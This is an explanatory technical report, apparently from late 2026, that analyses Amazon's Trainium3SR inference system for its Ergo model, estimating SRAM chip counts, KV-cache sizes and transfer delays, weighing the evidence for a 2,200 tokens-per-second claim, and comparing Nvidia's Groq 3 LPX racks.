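Both are far below Amazon's figure of 2,200 tokens per second for Trainium3SR, but neither is a hard limit. The earlier estimate was that 64 Trainium3s could generate up to 2,000 tokens per second for one user, assuming 8-bit weights and very fast links. It left out the KV cache, the arithmetic and software overhead. It also assumed that one user has all 64 chips, which would cost $67 an hour at SemiAnalysis's figure of $1.05 per chip-hour.

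## How does Trainium3SR divide the work between two kinds of chip?

Trainium3SR moves each request from Trainium3 to the SRAM chip when prefill ends and decode begins. Amazon has not disclosed how much memory the SRAM chip has or how many chips are in a system. But Ergo is so large that holding it entirely in SRAM would probably take hundreds of chips, perhaps more than a thousand.

### The path of a request

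Suppose a coding agent sends Ergo a 142,000-token prompt containing the code it has read so far and a new error message, and Ergo replies with a 444-token correction. These are the median lengths in SemiAnalysis's coding benchmark.

The request goes first to a group of Trainium3 chips, which do the prefill and predict the first token of the answer. If they still have the KV cache from earlier in the conversation, they process only the new tokens. Otherwise they process all 142,000.

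The SRAM chips need the KV cache to generate the second token, so the system has to copy it to them. Amazon's public description doesn't mention this step, but it follows from giving prefill to one chip and decode to another. Trainium3 can start copying before prefill ends by sending one layer's keys and values while it computes the next layer's. The user may see the first token before the copying finishes, in which case any delay in copying shows up as a pause before the second.

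The SRAM chips then generate the rest of the answer and extend their copy of the cache as they go. At Amazon's peak speed for Ergo, this takes 0.2 seconds, compared with 1.1 seconds on Trainium3 alone.

The agent applies the correction, runs its tests and soon sends another request that repeats the whole conversation. SRAM is too scarce to hold a conversation's cache between requests, so the system would probably keep the main copy in Trainium3's HBM. That copy lacks the keys and values for the 444 tokens that the SRAM chips generated. The SRAM chips could send them back, or Trainium3 could recompute them during the next prefill, which is quick for so few tokens. Either way, the full cache must be sent to the SRAM chips again for the next answer.

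### Two chips, one network, one software kit

According to Dolejš, Amazon describes the system as two chips, one scale-up network and one software development kit. Trainium3 provides arithmetic and a large memory, and the SRAM chip provides fast memory. Dotson reports that the pairing should make inference more power-efficient as well as faster, but gives no figure. This is plausible because moving data a short distance within a chip takes less energy than fetching it from a separate memory stack.

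The network carries the KV cache from Trainium3 to the SRAM chips in one large transfer per request. It also carries small, frequent messages among the SRAM chips, for which low latency matters more than bandwidth. Amazon hasn't said whether the SRAM chips use the same switches as the Trainium3 UltraServers.

A group of Trainium3s and a much larger group of SRAM chips will divide the model differently, so the software has to divide the cache again when moving it between them. Both chips also need to support the same number format, and each weight needs an assigned location in the SRAM. The compiler assigns these locations on Trainium3, and the same approach would suit the SRAM chip, because the program could then fetch each weight without searching for it.

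### What is known about the SRAM chip

Trainium3 uses SRAM only as working space, while the SRAM chip uses it as main memory. The next table compares the two chips. Its Trainium3 figures for memory and arithmetic match those in Electronic Specifier's *Key features of AWS’ new AI chip, Trainium3*.

| | Trainium3 | SRAM chip |
|---|---|---|
| Main memory | HBM3E, beside the processor | SRAM, on the processor |
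| Memory capacity | 144 GB | Undisclosed |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.9 TB/s | Undisclosed |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 2.52 petaflops | Undisclosed |
| Links to other chips | 2.56 TB/s | Undisclosed |
| Chips per system | Up to 144 in an UltraServer | Undisclosed |
| Role in Trainium3SR | Prefill | Decode |

The only reported figure for the memory's speed comes from LeMagIT, which says in a headline that AWS now has memory 58 times as fast. The summary below gives a fivefold speedup in generating tokens, so the 58 must describe the memory itself. It isn't clear what memory LeMagIT is comparing it with.

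The most natural comparison is between the bandwidth of one SRAM chip and that of one Trainium3, which is 4.9 TB/s. That would put the SRAM chip at about 284 TB/s (58 × 4.9). If the comparison is with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator* lists at 8 TB/s, the figure becomes 464 TB/s. Amazon could also have compared whole machines. Sixty-four Trainium3s read 314 TB/s between them, and 58 times that is about 18,200 TB/s, or only 33 TB/s for each of the 550 SRAM chips. "Faster" could also refer to the delay before data starts to arrive, in which case the number doesn't measure bandwidth.

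The 284 TB/s figure is unlikely to be the total for a whole system. With 550 chips, each would read about 0.5 TB/s, a tenth of what a single Trainium3 reads from HBM, so there would be no point in building Trainium3SR.

284 TB/s per chip is a reasonable guess, and would be much faster than Trainium3's memory. At that speed, a chip with 0.5 GB of SRAM would read everything it holds in 1.8 microseconds, whereas a Trainium3 takes 29 milliseconds to read its entire 144 GB.

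It may seem odd that memory 58 times as fast makes Ergo only 5.5 times as fast. But decode also includes arithmetic, messages between chips and software overhead, and faster memory shortens none of these. Ergo takes 2.5 milliseconds per token on Trainium3 and 0.455 on Trainium3SR. Suppose the new system reads memory 58 times as fast and everything else takes as long as before. If reading takes m milliseconds on Trainium3 and the rest takes r, then:

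m + r = 2.5

m/58 + r = 0.455

This gives about 2.08 milliseconds for reading and 0.42 for the rest. On Trainium3SR, reading would shrink to 0.036 milliseconds, or 8 percent of the time per token. Even infinitely fast memory would then raise the speed only from 2,200 to about 2,400 tokens per second. The real split will differ, because the two systems use different numbers of chips and may guess tokens ahead in different ways. But if the factor of 58 is roughly right, memory is no longer the main limit on Ergo's speed on this system.

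### Fitting Ergo into SRAM

The SRAM has to hold all of Ergo's weights, even though each token uses only 5 percent of them. The model activates experts separately for each token and each layer, so any expert may be needed within a few microseconds. Fetching an expert from slower memory would lose much of the speed gained by using SRAM.

Ergo's 1.1 trillion weights take up 1.1 TB at 8 bits each and 550 GB at 4 bits. The number of chips needed depends on an unknown, the capacity of each chip:

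| Assumed SRAM per chip | Chips for Ergo at 8 bits | Chips for Ergo at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 GB | 2,200 | 1,100 |
| 1 GB | 1,100 | 550 |
| 2 GB | 550 | 275 |
| 4 GB | 275 | 138 |
| 44 GB | 25 | 13 |

The actual 4-bit version of Ergo is 626 GB, so the last column should be about 14 percent higher. The chips also need room for the KV cache and intermediate results.

An ordinary chip can't hold as much SRAM as the bottom of the table lists. On a 3-nanometer process like Trainium3's, an SRAM cell covers about 0.021 square micrometers, and a lithography machine can print at most 858 square millimeters in one exposure. A chip of that size containing only SRAM cells would hold about 5 GB. It also needs room for arithmetic units, wiring and links, so 2 GB or less seems more likely, unless Amazon joins or stacks several pieces of silicon. The 44 GB row is the capacity of Cerebras's WSE-3, a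 processor that takes up most of a silicon wafer.

With 2 GB or less per chip, the system needs at least 275 SRAM chips to hold the 4-bit weights, and over 300 for the version Amazon distributes. With 0.5 GB per chip, it needs more than a thousand. Amazon has not said which format Turbo mode uses, but the 8-bit version would need twice as many chips, so Amazon has a strong incentive to use 4 bits.

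One user can't keep all 1,100 chips busy. If Ergo has 72 layers, like the Mistral model closest to it in size, there are about 15 chips per layer. A token passes through one layer's group of chips at a time, which leaves the other groups free to process other users' tokens. Up to 72 users could therefore have a token in the machine at once, each at a different layer and each still getting 2,200 tokens per second, for a total of about 158,000 tokens per second.

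This is a best case, because it assumes that tokens never queue for the same chips. But it shows why an SRAM system can serve more than one user at once. A system with barely enough bandwidth for one fast user would slow down as soon as a second arrived, but an SRAM system needs so many chips to hold the model that it has far more bandwidth than one user can use.

### The size of the KV cache

The users' KV caches can take up nearly as much SRAM as the model. EconoTimes' *Amazon Opens Amazon Ergo Weights* (2026) reports that Ergo has a context window of 1 million tokens, which is the most text it can process at once.

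Ergo's sliding-window layers keep the cache small, and so does grouped-query attention, which Xie and colleagues also list. A model normally compares tokens in several ways at once, using units called heads. With grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values, so the machine stores fewer of them.

Working out the size takes some assumptions. Suppose Ergo has 72 layers, 18 that look back over the whole text and 54 with a window of 1,024 tokens. Suppose also that each layer has eight sets of keys and values with 128 numbers each, as in Llama-405B, and stores each number in one byte. Every token then takes up 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 bytes in each layer that remembers it. For a conversation of n tokens, longer than the window, the cache is:

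18 × 2,048 × n + 54 × 2,048 × 1,024 bytes

The first part of the cache grows by 37 KB per token, and the second is a fixed 113 MB. A conversation of 142,000 tokens therefore has a cache of 5.3 GB, which would fill 11 chips with 0.5 GB each. A full context of 1 million tokens takes 37 GB, or 74 chips for one user. With 16-bit numbers, the cache sizes and chip counts double.

If all 72 users in the example had conversations of 142,000 tokens, their caches would take up about 385 GB and need 770 chips on top of the 1,100 for the weights. With conversations of 10,000 tokens, the 72 caches would take up only 35 GB.

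Dolejš describes an Amazon compression technique, Computed Permutation Trellis Coding, that made the KV cache 3.5 times smaller in the company's internal tests without hurting the model's quality. At that ratio, the 5.3 GB cache would shrink to about 1.5 GB. But Amazon announced the technique as a feature of Trainium4, due in late 2027, and it is unclear whether the SRAM chip can use it.

### When moving the cache isn't worth it

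Copying the cache adds a delay that running entirely on Trainium3 would avoid. Trainium3SR generates each token 2.05 milliseconds faster than Trainium3, so it saves time overall only when the answer is long enough for those savings to exceed the copying time.

The table shows the transfer time at 1.15 TB/s, the one-way bandwidth of a single Trainium3's links, and at 50 GB/s, the bandwidth of a standard 400-gigabit network connection. The number in brackets is how many answer tokens it takes for the faster decode to make up for the transfer time.

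| Context | KV cache | Copy at 1.15 TB/s | Copy at 50 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 0.48 GB | 0.4 ms (1 token) | 10 ms (5 tokens) |
| 142,000 tokens | 5.3 GB | 4.7 ms (3 tokens) | 107 ms (53 tokens) |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 37 GB | 32 ms (16 tokens) | 740 ms (362 tokens) |

On a fast scale-up network, moving the cache from Trainium3 to Trainium3SR saves time for nearly any answer. On an ordinary data-center connection, a one-line command from an agent that has read a million tokens would arrive later than if Trainium3 had generated it. Sending each layer's cache during prefill and using many links at once each hide much of the delay. Both work best when Trainium3 has to process a request from the beginning. If most of the cache already exists from an earlier request, prefill is short and leaves little time to copy the cache in the background.

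At the other extreme, Ergo can write up to 128,000 tokens in one answer, according to EconoTimes. That would take over five minutes at 400 tokens per second and just under one minute at 2,200. Even the slowest transfer in the table is negligible compared with that saving of more than four minutes.

Slow transfers also waste SRAM. The system must reserve space for a cache before copying it in, and that space does nothing useful until the last layer arrives. If the transfer takes 107 milliseconds and writing the response takes 200, loading would take up about a third of a conversation's time on the SRAM chips. At 1.15 TB/s, the share falls to about 2 percent.

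Amazon also has to balance the numbers of the two kinds of chip. Suppose a group of Trainium3s takes one second to read the new part of a request and the SRAM chips take 0.2 seconds to write the reply. It would take five groups of Trainium3s to keep one user's place on the SRAM chips occupied, and there may be dozens of places. If customers switch from short corrections to writing whole programs, the SRAM chips become the bottleneck and many of the Trainium3s sit idle. A machine that does both phases on the same chips doesn't have this problem. Idle Trainium3s can at least take over decode for customers who haven't paid for speed, but the SRAM chips are harder to reuse.

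### Two ways to divide decode

So far, the SRAM chips have done all of decode. In another possible design, the two kinds of chip would share it. Trainium3 would keep the KV cache in HBM and do the attention step of each layer, while the SRAM chips would hold the experts and do the feed-forward step.

The main argument for this second design is that it saves space in SRAM. The experts make up about 98 percent of Ergo's weights, and their size stays the same however many people use the model, while the KV cache grows with every user and every token. Keeping the cache in HBM would leave the scarce SRAM for weights, and the cache would never have to move to the SRAM chips.

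This division would require the two kinds of chip to exchange data twice per layer. Trainium3 would finish the attention step and send the result to the SRAM chips, which would apply the experts and send their result back for the next layer. Over 72 layers, that makes 144 transfers per token. If each took 1.5 microseconds, the delay that Davies and colleagues allow for an exchange among many chips, the transfers alone would take 216 of the 455 microseconds available for each token at 2,200 tokens per second.

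Trainium3 would also have to read the cache and the attention weights from HBM for every token. For a conversation of 142,000 tokens, that is roughly 22 GB with 8-bit weights, which 64 Trainium3s could read in about 71 microseconds. The chips would probably also have to combine their partial results once per layer, which would take another 108 microseconds. That brings the total to 395 microseconds per token. At 2,200 tokens per second, 60 microseconds would remain for the experts and all the arithmetic, so the design could just about reach that speed on these assumptions. Guessing several tokens per pass would make that speed much easier to reach, since one set of crossings could serve all of them.

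Ergo's sliding-window layers allow a compromise. On the assumptions above, the 18 layers that attend to the whole text hold 98 percent of a 142,000-token cache. If Trainium3 did the attention step only in those layers, the number of crossings would fall from 144 to 36 and their total delay from 216 microseconds to 54. The SRAM chips would have to store the short caches of the other 54 layers, which take up only about 110 MB per user.

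Amazon's statements, as reported, support the first design. Dolejš writes that the new chip takes over decode, which he defines as the gradual generation of the answer. EconoTimes writes that Trainium3 handles the request and the SRAM chip "manages response generation". Dotson adds that the new chip can "remember" the prefill, which suggests it holds the KV cache. None of the three mentions dividing the layers between the chips.

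These are short descriptions for a general audience, though, and a reporter could easily use the same words for the second design. Dotson also describes the memory chip as "handing back what's needed" when the model has to remember something, which sounds more like two chips working together during decode. The single scale-up network is weak evidence for the same design. If the cache crosses between the two kinds of chip only once per request, an ordinary fast network would often be enough, whereas a design that crosses 144 times per token needs the best links available. But the SRAM chips need such a network among themselves in any case, and Amazon may have attached Trainium3 to it for convenience.

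The first design is more likely on this evidence. It also requires Amazon to fit both Ergo and its users' conversations into SRAM, so Turbo mode may well have a shorter context limit than Ergo's usual million tokens.

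## How strong is the evidence for 2,200 tokens per second?

The evidence is thin so far. The figure is Amazon's own, it is a peak speed, and it comes from a model that Amazon designed together with the chip. As of early December 2026, nobody outside the company appears to have published a speed test of Turbo mode. One developer has timed Ergo in standard mode and got about 290 tokens per second, well below Amazon's figure of 400.

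Still, 2,200 tokens per second is plausible. Nvidia's researchers concluded that hardware can fairly easily reach 2,000 tokens per second per user. It is unclear how often a paying customer would see that speed.

### What Amazon claims

Amazon says Ergo generates more than 400 tokens per second on Bedrock with standard Trainium3 chips, and that similar models generally run at less than half that speed. For Turbo mode, Dotson reports "peak speeds of up to 2,200 output tokens per second". Other reporters don't mention that this is a peak. Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, writes that Ergo "reaches" 2,200. Gillin (2026), in *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads*, adds that this is about 5.5 times the standard speed.

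That ratio divides a maximum by a minimum. Suppose Ergo typically generates 450 tokens per second in standard mode and 1,500 in Turbo mode, with occasional peaks of 2,200. Amazon's statements about the two speeds would all be true, but the typical speedup would be a factor of 3.3.

The comparison with similar models is harder to check, because the reports don't name the models or the hardware they ran on.

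### What the figure leaves out

Several conditions can change a speed figure a great deal. Amazon has given only the first one in this table:

| Condition | Why it matters | For the 2,200 figure |
|---|---|---|
| Peak or typical speed | A peak may last only a moment | Peak |
| Prompt length | A longer prompt means more KV cache to read | Undisclosed |
| Batch size | Other users' requests compete for the same chips | Undisclosed |
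| Number format | 4-bit weights halve the data compared with 8-bit | Undisclosed |
| Speculative decoding | Predictable text comes out faster | Undisclosed |
| Time to first token | Output speed usually excludes this wait | Undisclosed |
| Number of chips | It largely determines the cost | Undisclosed |

Speculative decoding alone could explain a large gap between peak and typical speed. Suppose Turbo mode predicts four tokens ahead, and Amazon recorded its peak of 2,200 tokens per second on text so predictable that every prediction was right, so each pass yielded five tokens. On more ordinary text, where each prediction has an 80 percent chance of being right, a pass would yield 3.36 tokens on average, and speed would fall to about 1,480 tokens per second.

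Batch size could matter just as much. Few customers have access during the limited preview, so early users may share the machine with very few others. They could see higher speeds than Turbo mode delivers once Amazon opens it to everyone.

In November 2026, vLLM announced a speed for a DeepSeek model on one rack of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, along with most of the conditions behind it. The announcement gives the workload (SemiAnalysis's AgentX), the throughput per chip, and the speed that about 90 percent of users reach or exceed, which was 387 tokens per second. Amazon would need to publish similar details for Turbo mode before anyone could compare it fairly with other systems.

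### The one outside speed test

The only published outside measurement of Ergo's speed seems to be by はしもと (Hashimoto), a pseudonymous Japanese developer. A few hours after the announcement, Hashimoto ran 40 homemade questions in Japanese through Ergo and seven other open-weights models on Bedrock. Ergo generated about 290 tokens per second, including thinking tokens, which is 28 percent below 400.

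The shortfall may be due more to the way speed was measured than to Amazon's chips. Ergo is a reasoning model, so it writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and Bedrock sent nothing back during that time. A calculation that counts these hidden tokens must also count the time before the answer starts, which includes prefill and network delays. If a service waits one second and then writes 1,000 tokens at 400 per second, the request takes 3.5 seconds and the average is only 286 tokens per second. Heavy traffic on launch day could also have slowed the model.

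Trainium3 peaked at about 350 tokens per second with GLM in the AgentX benchmark, which gives Amazon's standard figure some support. Ergo is unlikely to be much slower, since Amazon tuned it for its own hardware.

The evidence for Amazon's claim about similar models is weaker. In Hashimoto's test, Kimi K3.1, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about as fast as Ergo. If Hashimoto tested Kimi K3.1 Pro High Speed, a version offered on Bedrock, Amazon's claim might still hold for ordinary versions of such models. But a Bedrock customer choosing between Ergo and the Kimi model tested would see little difference in speed.

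More measurements should follow soon, at least for standard mode. By 3 December, ModelIndex's *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed nine ways to rent Ergo from seven companies, but its columns for speed and time to first token were still empty.

When Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI services, measures Turbo mode, its result will probably be well below 2,200 tokens per second even if Amazon's figure is accurate. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology*, the output speed in its time-per-task figures is an average over each request's full duration. The next table shows how this averaging would lower Amazon's two speeds if every request started with a one-second wait.

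| Length of the output | Average at 400 tokens/s | Average at 2,200 tokens/s | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 286 | 688 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 tokens | 385 | 1,803 | 4.7 |

### Faster thinking

When a model reasons before answering, faster decode shortens the user's wait for the answer to begin. It can't shorten the wait for the first token, but that token usually belongs to the hidden reasoning. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* therefore separates the time to the first token from the time to the first answer token, which includes the reasoning.

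On long texts, Hashimoto waited about 12 seconds before any data arrived. If Ergo was thinking for nearly all of that time, it generated roughly 3,500 tokens at 290 per second. At 2,200 per second, the same thinking would take 1.6 seconds. This may be the most noticeable benefit of Turbo mode for someone waiting for a response. It depends on sustaining that speed over thousands of tokens.

Such waits are common. In mid-November, before Ergo came out, Artificial Analysis' *Amazon Bedrock* listed 38 seconds to the first answer token for Kimi K3.1 Pro High Speed. For Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model from Anthropic, it listed 7.5 seconds at the lowest reasoning setting and 371 seconds at the highest.

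### A model that suits the chip

Ergo is a favorable test for Trainium3SR. According to Mzekandaba, Amazon says it co-designed the model with the system. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that Amazon optimized Ergo for its own chips and that it is unclear how easily customers can run it elsewhere. The 2,200 figure therefore reflects both the model and the hardware.

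Most of Ergo's design is nevertheless ordinary. Xie and colleagues call it "very conservative" and find no architectural innovations in it that date from after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. They approve, because a conservative design let Amazon concentrate on the training data. Many other open models share the features that make Ergo fast.

The mixture of experts matters most. The machine reads only 5 percent of the weights for each token, so at a given memory bandwidth, the speed limit for a single user is twenty times as high as it would be if the machine read all of them. Mistral's largest model has almost the same proportion of active weights, so it should benefit about as much.

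Sliding-window attention, which Ergo uses in three of every four layers, matters mainly for long conversations. With the 72 layers assumed earlier, a conversation of 142,000 tokens has a KV cache of about 5.3 GB. If every layer attended to the whole conversation, the cache would be 21 GB. Sliding-window attention therefore reduces the number of 0.5 GB SRAM chips needed to hold one user's conversation from 42 to 11.

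Ergo's least common feature is ReLU², the function inside its experts. Most open models use SwiGLU, which needs three weight matrices per expert, while ReLU² needs only two. The first matrix expands the token's list of numbers, ReLU² turns the negative ones into zeros, and the second matrix shrinks the list again. Xie and colleagues write that no other open frontier model uses ReLU², despite its benefits for speed.

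The zeros could save more time. When a number is zero, the chip doesn't need the weights it would be multiplied by in the second matrix. If half the numbers were zero, the chip could skip half of that matrix, or a quarter of the expert's weights. The eight chosen experts account for about 34 billion of Ergo's 55 billion active weights, so the chip would read about 8 billion fewer weights per token, or 15 percent. The saving shrinks when a machine processes several tokens at once, because each token has zeros in different places. Amazon has not said whether Trainium3SR skips weights this way.

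Ergo also applies normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the model within a steady range, more often than strictly necessary. This makes training more stable and makes it easier to store the weights with fewer bits. The main version of Ergo that Amazon distributes on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, uses a 4-bit format called MXFP4. The 2,200 figure probably comes from 4-bit weights too, because SRAM is scarce.

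Other models that Amazon adapts to Trainium3SR may run nearly as fast as Ergo if they activate a similar share of their weights and have small KV caches. A model with twice as many active weights, or one that needs 8 bits per weight, would probably be slower or need more chips.

### How good is Ergo?

A small, weak model can easily be fast, so 2,200 tokens per second is impressive only if Ergo's answers are good. Amazon compares Ergo with 12 other models on 12 benchmarks. It ran most of the tests itself and marks the scores it took from independent public leaderboards. The table shows six of the benchmarks. Higher scores are better, and all are out of 100 except those for Briefcase-AA, which uses Elo ratings, as chess does.

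| Benchmark | Source of the scores | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE (Amazon's private coding tasks) | Amazon | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 |
| DeepSWE (coding) | Amazon | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | Amazon; public leaderboard for Opus | 46.2 | 63.3 | 65.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 (science) | Amazon | 21.3 | 35.7 | 61.2 |
| AutomationBench-AA (professional work) | Public leaderboard | 70.0 | 73.3 | 69.5 |
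| Briefcase-AA 1.1 (professional work) | Public leaderboard | 1615 | 1672 | 1797 |

Ergo beats Kimi on all three of Amazon's private benchmarks but on only one of the nine public ones, FrontierSWE v2. Amazon considers the private tasks its most objective measure because it kept their data out of training. That is an advantage, since models can do well on public tests by having seen similar problems. But the tasks come from Amazon's businesses, and outsiders can't check them. Kimi is slightly ahead on the two benchmarks where every score comes from a public leaderboard.

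Ergo trails the best closed models by more than Amazon suggested. Gillin reports that Peter DeSantis, who leads Amazon's work on chips and AI models, said in the keynote that Ergo falls only slightly short of the newest closed models. Ergo scores slightly higher than Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE and AutomationBench-AA, but gets only about a third of Opus's score on Terminal-Bench Science. On the usual Elo scale, the Briefcase-AA ratings imply that in direct comparisons with Ergo, Opus would win about 74 percent of the time and Kimi about 58 percent. DeSantis also said Ergo was ahead of the best models from a few months earlier, and Amazon's scores mostly support that.

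In Hashimoto's small test, Ergo tied for third among the eight models, with 78 correct answers out of 80. Kimi K3.1 got all 80, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. More unusually, Ergo answered one Japanese question entirely in Chinese and mixed Korean words into another answer.

AWS says Turbo mode works "without changing the model or compromising the results", in Gillin's words. Speculative decoding fits that description, because the full model checks every guess. If standard mode uses 8 bits per weight and Turbo mode uses 4, Turbo mode might be slightly less accurate. Anyone with access to the preview could test this claim by running the same benchmark in both modes and recording the speed of each run.

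## How do the rival systems from Nvidia and Cerebras work?

Nvidia and Cerebras both announced machines that decode from SRAM before Amazon did. Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX spreads a model over hundreds of small chips, while Cerebras makes one chip nearly as large as a silicon wafer. Both companies have published speeds above Amazon's 2,200 tokens per second. But Nvidia's figure is for a model with less than 3 percent as many weights as Ergo, and Cerebras's is a maximum across several models.

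### Nvidia's deal with Groq

Groq is a startup that designs SRAM-based inference chips, which it calls language processing units (LPUs). In December 2025 it licensed its technology to Nvidia under what it described as a non-exclusive agreement. Its founder Jonathan Ross, its president Sunny Madra and other staff moved to Nvidia. Groq stayed independent under a new chief executive, Simon Edwards, and kept its cloud service.

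The price is usually given as $20 billion. 凤凰网's *英伟达高管称Groq机架已全面量产 AI推理“低延迟”大战升温* (2026) repeats that figure and calls the deal Nvidia's largest acquisition, although Nvidia bought a license, not the company. Nvidia's annual report gives a lower amount. According to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026), Nvidia paid $13.0 billion at closing and owed another $4.0 billion, including interest, within a year.

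Nvidia recorded $2.5 billion of that as technology and $14.4 billion as goodwill, the amount a buyer pays beyond the value of the assets it can identify separately. Accounting rules count the value of newly acquired staff as goodwill, so Nvidia may have paid more for Groq's engineers and their future work than for the existing designs.

Nvidia announced the resulting product, Groq 3 LPX, in March 2026. Samsung makes the chips, whereas TSMC makes Nvidia's GPUs. The Groq chips also need no HBM, so Nvidia should be able to make more of them without making fewer GPUs.

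### The LPX rack

An LPX rack contains 256 Groq chips. The table shows the figures that Nvidia lists for each chip and for the rack:

| | One Groq chip | LPX rack |
|---|---|---|
| SRAM | 500 MB | 128 GB |
| SRAM bandwidth | 150 TB/s | 40 PB/s |
| Links between chips | 2.5 TB/s | 640 TB/s |
| DDR5 (ordinary server memory) | Not listed | 12 TB |

The rack's bandwidth figure is rounded up slightly, since 256 chips at 150 TB/s each provide 38.4 petabytes (PB) per second. Each chip's bandwidth is about half the 284 TB/s that seemed a reasonable guess for Amazon's SRAM chip.

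Nvidia's newest GPU, Rubin, has 288 GB of HBM and reads it at 22 TB/s, according to CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU*. The Groq chip's memory is therefore nearly seven times as fast, but a Rubin holds 576 times as much.

The whole rack has less SRAM than one Trainium3 has HBM. The 4-bit version of Ergo, at 626 GB, would need five racks, or 1,280 chips, leaving only 14 GB for all users' KV caches. The DDR5 could hold far larger models but is much too slow to decode from at thousands of tokens per second. Nvidia describes running trillion-weight models across "hundreds to thousands of chips", which fits this calculation.

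### A timetable for every message

Messages between chips were what limited large groups of Trainium3s in the earlier estimate. Groq's design reduces the delay for each one.

Nvidia divides that delay into two parts. "First bit latency" is the time the chips take to choose a link, synchronize the sender and receiver, and resolve conflicts when two chips need the same link. Transfer time is how long the data then take to cross the link.

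Decode for a single user involves very small messages, so the delay before the first bit arrives matters more. The Groq chips exchange data in pieces of 320 bytes. Each link carries 112 gigabits per second, or 14 GB/s, so a piece crosses it in about 23 nanoseconds. If two chips needed one microsecond to set up the transfer, the setup would take over 40 times as long as the transfer itself.

Groq avoids this by scheduling every transfer before the model starts. Its chips are deterministic, so a given operation always takes the same number of clock cycles. This lets the compiler work out when each chip will finish each result and which of its 96 links will carry it. The sender transmits each result on the cycle it is ready, and the receiver uses it on the cycle it arrives. If two chips have no direct link, another chip passes the data on.

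The compiler also overlaps messages with arithmetic. Each column of a matrix multiplication's result is a separate calculation, so a chip can send the first 320 columns while it computes the next 320.

A fixed timetable works best when the work is known in advance. In a mixture-of-experts model like Ergo, the choice of experts depends on the token, so it can't be known at compile time. The compiler could reserve time for any possible choice, but some of that time would go unused. Nvidia's published speed test used a model without experts, so there is little evidence yet on how much this matters.

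### Three ways to work beside Vera Rubin

Nvidia doesn't present LPX as a replacement for its GPUs. 凤凰网 quotes Dion Harris, a senior director at Nvidia, who explained that the aim is to give each part of the workload a processor with the right price and the right amount of power. Operators install LPX next to Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 Rubin GPUs. Nvidia describes three ways to divide the work:

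| Arrangement | Rubin GPUs | Groq chips | Data sent between the racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill and decode | Prefill | All of decode | KV cache, once per turn |
| Attention and feed-forward | Prefill, attention and storage of the KV cache | Feed-forward layers | Intermediate results, once per full-attention layer |
| Drafting | Run the large model and check the guesses | Run a small model that guesses ahead | Guesses and corrections |

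Amazon seems to have chosen the prefill and decode arrangement for Trainium3SR.

The attention and feed-forward arrangement saves a lot of SRAM by keeping the caches in the GPUs' HBM. By the earlier estimate, an Ergo conversation of 1 million tokens needs a 37 GB cache, so three of these caches would nearly fill an LPX rack's SRAM. The 72 GPUs have 20.7 TB of HBM, enough for about 560 caches if it held nothing else.

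Nvidia appears to favor this arrangement for large models. According to Nvidia's launch coverage, the GPUs and Groq chips "jointly compute every layer", which doesn't fit the other two arrangements. The racks exchange data only once per full-attention layer, which suggests that the Groq chips handle sliding-window layers alone. If Ergo has 18 full-attention layers out of 72, as assumed earlier, each token would make 18 round trips between the racks instead of 72.

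Drafting is speculative decoding with the two models on different hardware. The Groq chips hold only the small guessing model, so a single rack could be enough even for a very large main model. But the GPUs still have to run the main model, which limits the speed.

If each guess has an 80 percent chance of being accepted, as assumed earlier, going from four guesses to eight raises the average output per pass from 3.36 tokens to 4.33. The average can't exceed five however many guesses the Groq chips supply, so reaching 2,200 tokens per second would take at least 440 passes per second on the GPUs.

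In all three arrangements, the operator has to decide how many of each machine to buy. 凤凰网 reports that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, planned to give Groq chips about a quarter of the data-center space meant for coding and to use Vera Rubin for the rest.

### What the speed test measured

The evidence for LPX is stronger than for Trainium3SR because an outside firm, Artificial Analysis, measured its speed. The test used Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model with 31 billion weights. Nvidia reports a median output speed of 3,431 tokens per second with 100,000 tokens of context and 3,382 with 10,000. The longer context evidently didn't slow the system down, and Nvidia expects it to maintain this speed with contexts of up to several hundred thousand tokens.

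Still, the machine was in one of Nvidia's own data centers, so it may not have been serving other customers. Nvidia also says LPX was four times as fast as the nearest alternative, which would put that alternative at about 860 tokens per second. The comparison applies only to Gemma 4 31B.

At the measured speed, the Groq rack takes 291 microseconds per token on average, and most of that time probably goes to arithmetic and messages rather than reading memory. Gemma takes up 62 GB at 16 bits per weight, and the whole rack, reading at once, could read the weights in 1.6 microseconds. If the chips read their shares one after another, each pass would take at least 413 microseconds, which would allow only 2,420 passes per second.

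Nvidia also ran its own test on coding questions from SPEED-Bench, an open-source benchmark. The median speed was 4,767 tokens per second, and a fifth of the answers exceeded 5,500. On a machine with a fixed timetable, an ordinary decode pass should take about the same time for any text, so the variation between questions suggests that Nvidia used speculative decoding, which works better on predictable text such as code.

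In these announcements, Nvidia gives no measured speed for a model as large as Ergo, but it shows a projection for "GPT-OSS 2T", a hypothetical version of OpenAI's open 120-billion-weight model enlarged to 2 trillion weights. At 4 bits per weight, that model would take up 1 TB, equal to the SRAM of eight LPX racks. Nvidia's claim of up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt for trillion-weight models is also a projection.

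### Is LPX available?

Nvidia (2026) announced on 24 August that LPX was in full production. Nebius, an AI cloud company, plans to be the first to offer it, through its Token Factory service. Groq plans to follow, using machines that Nvidia built with Groq's own technology.

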